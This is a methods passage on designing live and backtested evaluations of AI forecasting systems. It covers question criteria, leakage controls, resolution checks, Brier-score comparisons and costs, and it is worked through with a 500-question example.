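Each question's criteria must name a source, a fallback source and the circumstances that lead to annulment. One question from Wang and colleagues asks whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. It names the Office for National Statistics release of August 13 as the source. A fixed rule sets the threshold from figures published before the forecast date, so the outcome can't influence it.

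Two readers who didn't write the question should then apply the criteria to imagined outcomes. For the growth question, they might consider a figure of exactly 0.6%, a correction the next day, or a release that slips to September. If they reach different answers, the wording needs work. In the example, the team starts with 540 questions and the readers disagree on 48. The team fixes 30 of its own questions by rewriting them and drops the other 18, which include all the unclear market questions because the team can't change a platform's rules.

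Just before forecasting, someone has to check the news and the named source to make sure the question isn't already settled. The team finds 22 settled questions, which leaves 500.

The team then registers the questions and the planned analysis somewhere that records the date. The plan should specify the main score, which questions belong together and how to treat missing forecasts. In the test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some questions, mostly political ones, and the researchers scored each run only on the questions it answered. This favors a system that declines hard questions. Recording 50% for each missing forecast instead can penalize a system for declining. If it declines 3% of questions and would have scored 0.15 on them, its average score is worse by 0.003.

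The plan should also state the smallest difference the test can reliably detect. A pilot suggests that the score differences between A and B have a standard deviation of 0.15. With related groups like those in the calculation above, 500 questions provide as much information as about 385 independent ones. The smallest difference that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is therefore

2.8 × 0.15 / √385 ≈ 0.021.

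Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 forecasts are enough to detect a lead of 0.02 over the market. This formula would give the same number if the questions were independent and the standard deviation were about 0.13. The team would need about 570 questions to detect the same lead.

### During forecasting

Each forecast needs an exact time, since a date alone can be misleading. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* describes news that comes out after the stock market closes. A backtest that matches news to prices by date can trade on that news at the same day's closing price, before the news was published. When the researchers used the publication time and traded from the next opening, the same trading rule lost an average of 0.067% per trade.

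In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's benchmark, an agent first submits a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecasts and reveals the forecasts after the deadline. Rivals can't copy the forecasts while they are hidden, and anyone can later check them against the fingerprint to confirm that the agent hasn't changed them. Sending the forecasts to a trusted third party would be a simpler way to prevent both.

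The team should also record:

- the exact model version, prompt, settings and tools;
- every search and every page the system read, with the time;
- whether the system could see market prices or other people's forecasts;
- how many times it ran, and how the team combined the answers;
- what the forecasts cost.

Papers often omit these details. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers in which none of the eight about agents reported what it cost to run them. Cost matters because a system may do better simply by reading more. Among the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested, search tended to improve scores more for those that read more pages per question (rank correlation 0.83).

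In the example, A and B forecast during the same six hours. The team hides the market prices and blocks prediction-market sites. It runs each system three times per question and averages the answers, because a model's probabilities can vary from run to run.

### Extra steps for a backtest

A backtest should use questions that resolved after the model's release, if there are enough of them. *OracleProto* uses a weaker rule, admitting a question for a model only if the forecast date is on or after the model's training cutoff. Questions that fail this rule are excluded, not marked wrong. Models can therefore face different questions, so a fair ranking can use only the questions they share.

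The forecaster should search only saved pages, and the evaluator has to block access to the live internet. *FutureSim* gives its agents file tools and a command line, which they could use to get around this restriction, so it disables web search and download commands and hides the folders with later articles.

The evaluator should also run a clean reference model, whose training ended before the test period. Zhang and Stadie recommend one similar to the tested model in ability and generation, and suggest asking it about events from the period to confirm that it doesn't know them. They chose their own reference by a rule they had registered before seeing any leakage estimates, so they couldn't pick the one with the most convenient result. If the two models are well matched, the evaluator can report a leakage-adjusted score and its interval next to the raw score.

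### At resolution

Two resolvers should settle every question without seeing the forecasts. They can be AI systems, but preferably not the models that made the forecasts. Bosse and colleagues found that most AI agents have trouble with search forms, pages that load data only after a click, and long PDF files, so questions that depend on such sources should go straight to human resolvers.

The team uses two AI resolvers from different companies. They agree on 460 of the 500 questions, or 92%. This sounds better than it is, because two resolvers who each answered Yes at random 30% of the time would agree on 58%. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

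(0.92 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.81.

Two people then examine the 40 disagreements. They annul 10 questions, agree on an answer for 15 and remain divided on the other 15. A third person decides those 15 for the main analysis. The team publishes the annulled questions with the forecasts and the reasons for each annulment, so that others can check whether the annulments helped one system.

The AI resolvers can agree and still be wrong, so one of the people also audits a random 100 of the 460 agreed answers and finds two errors. At that rate there would be about seven more among the 360 unchecked answers, but the 95% interval runs from one to 25. The team therefore checks another 60, choosing the questions where A's and B's forecasts differed most, since an error there would affect the comparison most. It finds no more errors. Choosing the questions where A had gained the most would have biased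 the result, because any corrections would have tended to count against A.

### In the analysis

The team subtracts A's score from B's on each of the 490 remaining questions and averages the results. To calculate the interval, it resamples whole groups of related questions, as Zhang and Stadie did with groups defined by source and month. It also scores the 15 contested questions both ways.

| Comparison | Lead in Brier score | 95% interval |
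|---|---|---|
| A over B, main analysis | 0.018 | 0.003 to 0.033 |
| A over B, treating all questions as independent | 0.018 | 0.005 to 0.031 |
| A over B, every contested question in B's favor | 0.011 | −0.004 to 0.026 |
| A over B, every contested question in A's favor | 0.023 | 0.008 to 0.038 |
| A over the market price, 196 questions | −0.009 | −0.030 to 0.012 |

The third person's decisions favored A on nine of the contested questions, where the two forecasts differed by an average of 20 points. Reversing those nine reduces A's lead by 2 × 0.2 × 9/490 ≈ 0.007. The team can report that A is probably better than B, but it should add that this result may not hold if the contested questions are resolved the other way. It has no evidence that A beats the market, since copying the market price would have earned a lead of zero over the market. Because no people forecast these questions, the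 team can't draw any conclusions about human-level skill.

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the log score and calibration alongside the Brier score. A useful forecast can look bad on calibration alone. In their example, 100 cardinals are eligible to become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favorites and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five wins, so events this forecaster put at 10% happen 20% of the time, which looks like poor calibration. But the second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

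### What does this cost?

In Bosse and colleagues' study, resolving a question took 13 minutes on average and up to 55 minutes. At that average, two people each resolving all 500 questions would need about 217 hours in total. The example needs only 255 human checks, or about 55 hours, because people look only at disagreements and samples. However, some errors may go undetected in the 300 answers that nobody checked.

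Reading the questions beforehand also adds 90 hours if each of the two readers spends five minutes on each of the 540 questions. But if an unclear question reaches the end of the process, several people have to argue over it, and it may still not count.

A snapshot backtest shifts much of the work to the beginning. FutureSearch estimates that its second set of about 1,500 questions required some 15 million saved pages.

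### Should researchers repair backtests or keep them for development?

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that live tests are the most trustworthy, but they disagree about how much to trust a backtest that researchers have cleaned up.

One reason to repair backtests is that good questions take a lot of work, and *OracleProto* objects that live benchmarks use each one only once. When a live score changes from one round to the next, it is also hard to tell whether the model improved or the questions got easier. Zhang and Stadie write that "backtests need not be discarded" if researchers have one good reference to measure leakage against, though they still prefer live evaluation where it is feasible.

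Some evidence suggests that repairs work. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, filtering the web lowered five models' scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100, and the filtered scores correlated strongly with results on a live leaderboard. But the filter may have caused part of the drop by blocking legitimate evidence. In *FinForesight*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested financial forecasts on past and live questions under three levels of control over the search results. Stricter control brought the backtest scores closer to the live ones. They recommend controlled backtests for timely feedback during development, a narrower use than replacing live tests.

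A backtest can correlate strongly with live results and still rank similar models in the wrong order. Suppose models' true Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, and each backtest score also contains an independent bias with a standard deviation of 0.01. The correlation between backtest and true scores would be 0.97, but the backtest would put two models whose true scores differ by 0.01 in the wrong order 24% of the time. Such a test can separate strong models from weak ones and detect large improvements, but it can't determine which of the leading systems is best or whether one of them has caught up with superforecasters.

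FutureSearch calls backtesting "absolutely core" to its work but warns that benchmark results don't carry over to real use. It offers forecasts made in advance as better evidence. A paper portfolio based on its August 2025 predictions returned 26.6% by May 2026, compared with 16.9% for the S&P 500. Nine months of hypothetical trades is a small sample, but the outcomes can't have leaked into the predictions.

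Backtesting may also become harder to fix. FutureSearch points out that if developers start training models continuously on the news, current models will have been trained on every recent period.
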